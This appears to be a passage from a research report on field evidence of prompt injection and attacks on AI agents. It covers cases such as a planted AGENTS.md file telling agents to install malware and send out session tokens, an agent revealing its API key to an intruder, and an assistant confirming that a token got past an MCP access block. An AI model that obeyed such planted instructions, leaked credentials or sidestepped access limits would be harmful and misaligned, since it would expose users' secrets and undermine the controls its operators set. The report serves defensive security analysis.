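Some attackers want to remain in the agent's software after the first theft. In November 2025, a worm (a program that copies itself between systems) called Shai-Hulud spread through hundreds of widely used code packages and stole developers' credentials. Its code became public in May 2026. Check Point Research reports that a copycat campaign called Megalodon then hit more than 5,500 code repositories in one afternoon. It planted code in Claude Code and other coding tools, where the code survived a restart without the attackers having to manipulate a model into saving anything.

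In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported finding an instruction file named AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for an agent to install a malicious package and send out session tokens. Anyone with such a token can use the victim's account without a password. Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage.

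The researchers could not determine how the file reached the computer. They suspect that a compromised website made the browser download it, which some sites can do without asking the user. In their tests, the attack worked on both Codex and Claude Code. A file in the Downloads folder has no effect on an agent that never works there, so counting such files would be a poor way to measure how many attacks succeeded.

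Ordinary businesses also try to plant lasting memories in agents. Microsoft's study of "Summarize with AI" buttons found 50 cases from 31 companies, according to Check Point Research. This is the clearest evidence that people outside research do this, although the companies were trying to attract customers and did not steal anything.

### Incidents with a victim

In the best-documented theft, an attacker stole an API key in March 2026 from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do (METR, 2026). The theft did not involve indirect prompt injection. A researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine controlled through a web dashboard. The dashboard was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently turned off the login check and left the dashboard open to the internet for several days.

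The attacker found the dashboard and asked an agent for its API key, which the agent revealed. The attacker also added their own login key to the machine, which gave them lasting access, and used the stolen API key for three weeks. The model use would have cost about $600,000, but METR did not lose that much because the model's developer had given it the credits for free.

METR was slow to notice because its normal work uses models heavily and often produces error messages. The stolen key also had no spending limit. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and now requires a security review before researchers put applications on the public internet.

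The attacker exfiltrated the key, then used it to get free computing power. The request reached the agent through the channel its user normally used, so a defence against indirect injection would not have helped. Working login protection would have stopped the attacker before any request reached the agent.

In July 2025, an attacker inserted instructions for an agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources into Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon unknowingly included them in an official release of the assistant's Visual Studio Code extension. Amazon said that an error in the attacker's code prevented the instructions from running and that no customer's systems changed.

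None of these incidents is a confirmed loss from indirect prompt injection. The AGENTS.md case comes closest, but Forever Security reports no meaningful damage. The web scans could not have found such a loss.

Although no losses have been confirmed, some may have gone undetected or unreported. The logs of a successful attack can look like ordinary work, as they did in the ServiceNow demonstration, and companies have little reason to publicise a theft. METR knew of its own case because the attacker used an unusual amount of computing power, but copying one contract would leave a much smaller trace.

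Attackers may also have easier ways to get what they want. Check Point Research describes a campaign called Bissa Scanner that collected login details for AI services from more than 30,000 configuration files that developers had accidentally exposed online. Attackers who can collect login details this way do not need to write an email that fools a particular agent. They could have more reason to target agents as developers protect these details better and connect agents to more valuable services.

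### Detections, tools for sale and professional tests

Check Point Research reports that detections of long malicious prompts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1 percent of everything it observed in May. The rate for short malicious prompts stayed about the same. Long prompts often contain web pages, documents or tool output, so Check Point Research considers the rise consistent with more indirect injection.

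The rise could also have occurred simply because prompts contain more outside text as people use agents more. Suppose the detector flags 2 percent of long prompts and no short ones. If long prompts grow from 10 to 50 percent of all prompts, the share flagged rises from 0.2 to 1 percent, even though the average long prompt is no more dangerous than before. Longer texts also create more chances for false alarms. In this example, agents' exposure would still have increased, but attackers would not necessarily have become more active.

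Criminals have started to advertise tools for indirect injection. At the end of July, Tarre (2026) reported in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* that sellers were offering them by subscription on closed forums. Cybersecurity Dive gives a price of $150 a month and says the tools hide prompts in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations. Proofpoint, which sells email security, found the advertisements and calls the methods "still experimental".

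Sellers who advertise these tools expect to find buyers, but the tools may not work, since criminals also cheat one another. Check Point Research found that buyers of AI models marketed for crime, such as WormGPT, often complained about their poor quality. Still, even mediocre tools could matter, because they would let people without much skill send large numbers of injections through channels that web scans cannot reach.

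Field evidence suggests that real attackers succeed far less often than professional testers. After testing deployed agents for a year, Microsoft's red team reported that its testers bypassed human approval with "very high frequency", more consistently than they exploited any other weakness. They used indirect injection and memory poisoning with high frequency, and often combined the two. In several tests, outside text led to data theft or access to further systems without the user doing anything except starting the agent.

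Microsoft gives these frequencies in words, without the number of agents tested or the share of attempts that worked. The results describe what skilled testers could do with time and permission, so they cannot be compared with the percentages from web scans. Microsoft also sells both agents and security products. The results are still good evidence that deployed agents have exploitable weaknesses, and they make it less likely that strong defences explain the shortage of confirmed losses.

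### Leaks without an attacker

Agents also leak secrets when nobody is attacking them. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes two cases found by NordLayer, which sells network security and a product that monitors companies' use of AI. In the first, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to get an access token from a file that also contained production passwords and credentials for the company's personnel system.

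The assistant read the whole file in each of ten sessions over three weeks, and its contents went to an outside AI service every time. Once, when the file was missing, the assistant retrieved all the environment variables on the computer, which exposed more passwords. It then told the engineer that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

The other case resembles privilege escalation. A company's MCP connection appeared to block an assistant from reading certain internal documents. An employee asked whether an API token would give access to them instead, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. No outsider was involved, and the employee may only have wanted to save time.

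Claude Code keeps a local settings file of the commands a developer has approved, and those commands sometimes contain passwords or keys. Check Point Research found that 428 of roughly 46,500 published npm packages included this file by mistake. About 33 of those files, or one in 13, held working credentials.

A monitoring system that counted every secret leaving a company would record the first NordLayer case as ten leaks, and an analyst who assumed an attacker was behind each one would overestimate the number of attacks. The passwords still have to be replaced, and limiting which files the agent can read would help against both accidental leaks and theft.

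### Goals in the field and in the laboratory

The next table compares the goals in two web studies with those in two of the laboratory experiments described earlier. It omits one of Sewani's ten payloads, which tried to manipulate the agent's output, and the purposes in Khodayari and colleagues' study that fit none of the columns.

| Source | Theft | Access or privileges | Damage, disruption or unauthorised writing | Money or promotion |
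|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues (15,387 planted instructions) | 13 | No separate category | 8,894 | 1,521 |
| Sewani (10 payloads) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Rashidi (20 test scenarios) | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, SynChain (90 test tasks) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Theft makes up 60 percent of Rashidi's scenarios but less than 0.1 percent of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. These figures are compatible because researchers choose test cases to study a danger and don't claim that the mix matches real attacks. But a success rate averaged over such a benchmark is not a reliable forecast for an agent that mostly reads public web pages.

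Public web pages probably contain so few theft attempts because the people who write them know little about the agents that will read them. A request for nonsense can work on almost any AI system, while theft requires an agent with private data and a way to send it out. Someone who writes an OpenClaw skill knows which program will load it and can expect many users to have credentials worth stealing. This would explain why the skills Ox flagged commonly contain instructions to send data out.

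In the attacks Check Point Research reviewed in late 2025, the most common goal was to extract an application's hidden instructions. Only nine of the planted web instructions asked for these. Someone who types directly into a company's chatbot can read its answer, so asking for the hidden instructions may reveal them immediately, but the owner of a web page usually doesn't see what a visiting agent writes.

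Benchmark designers have good reason to give theft more weight than its frequency on the web would suggest, since one stolen customer database can do more harm than thousands of nonsensical summaries. But testers who leave out promotion and false approvals will miss goals that people outside research already pursue. Bazinska and colleagues' categories of content injection and decision manipulation would cover most of these goals, including that of the scam page written to get an AI reviewer's approval.
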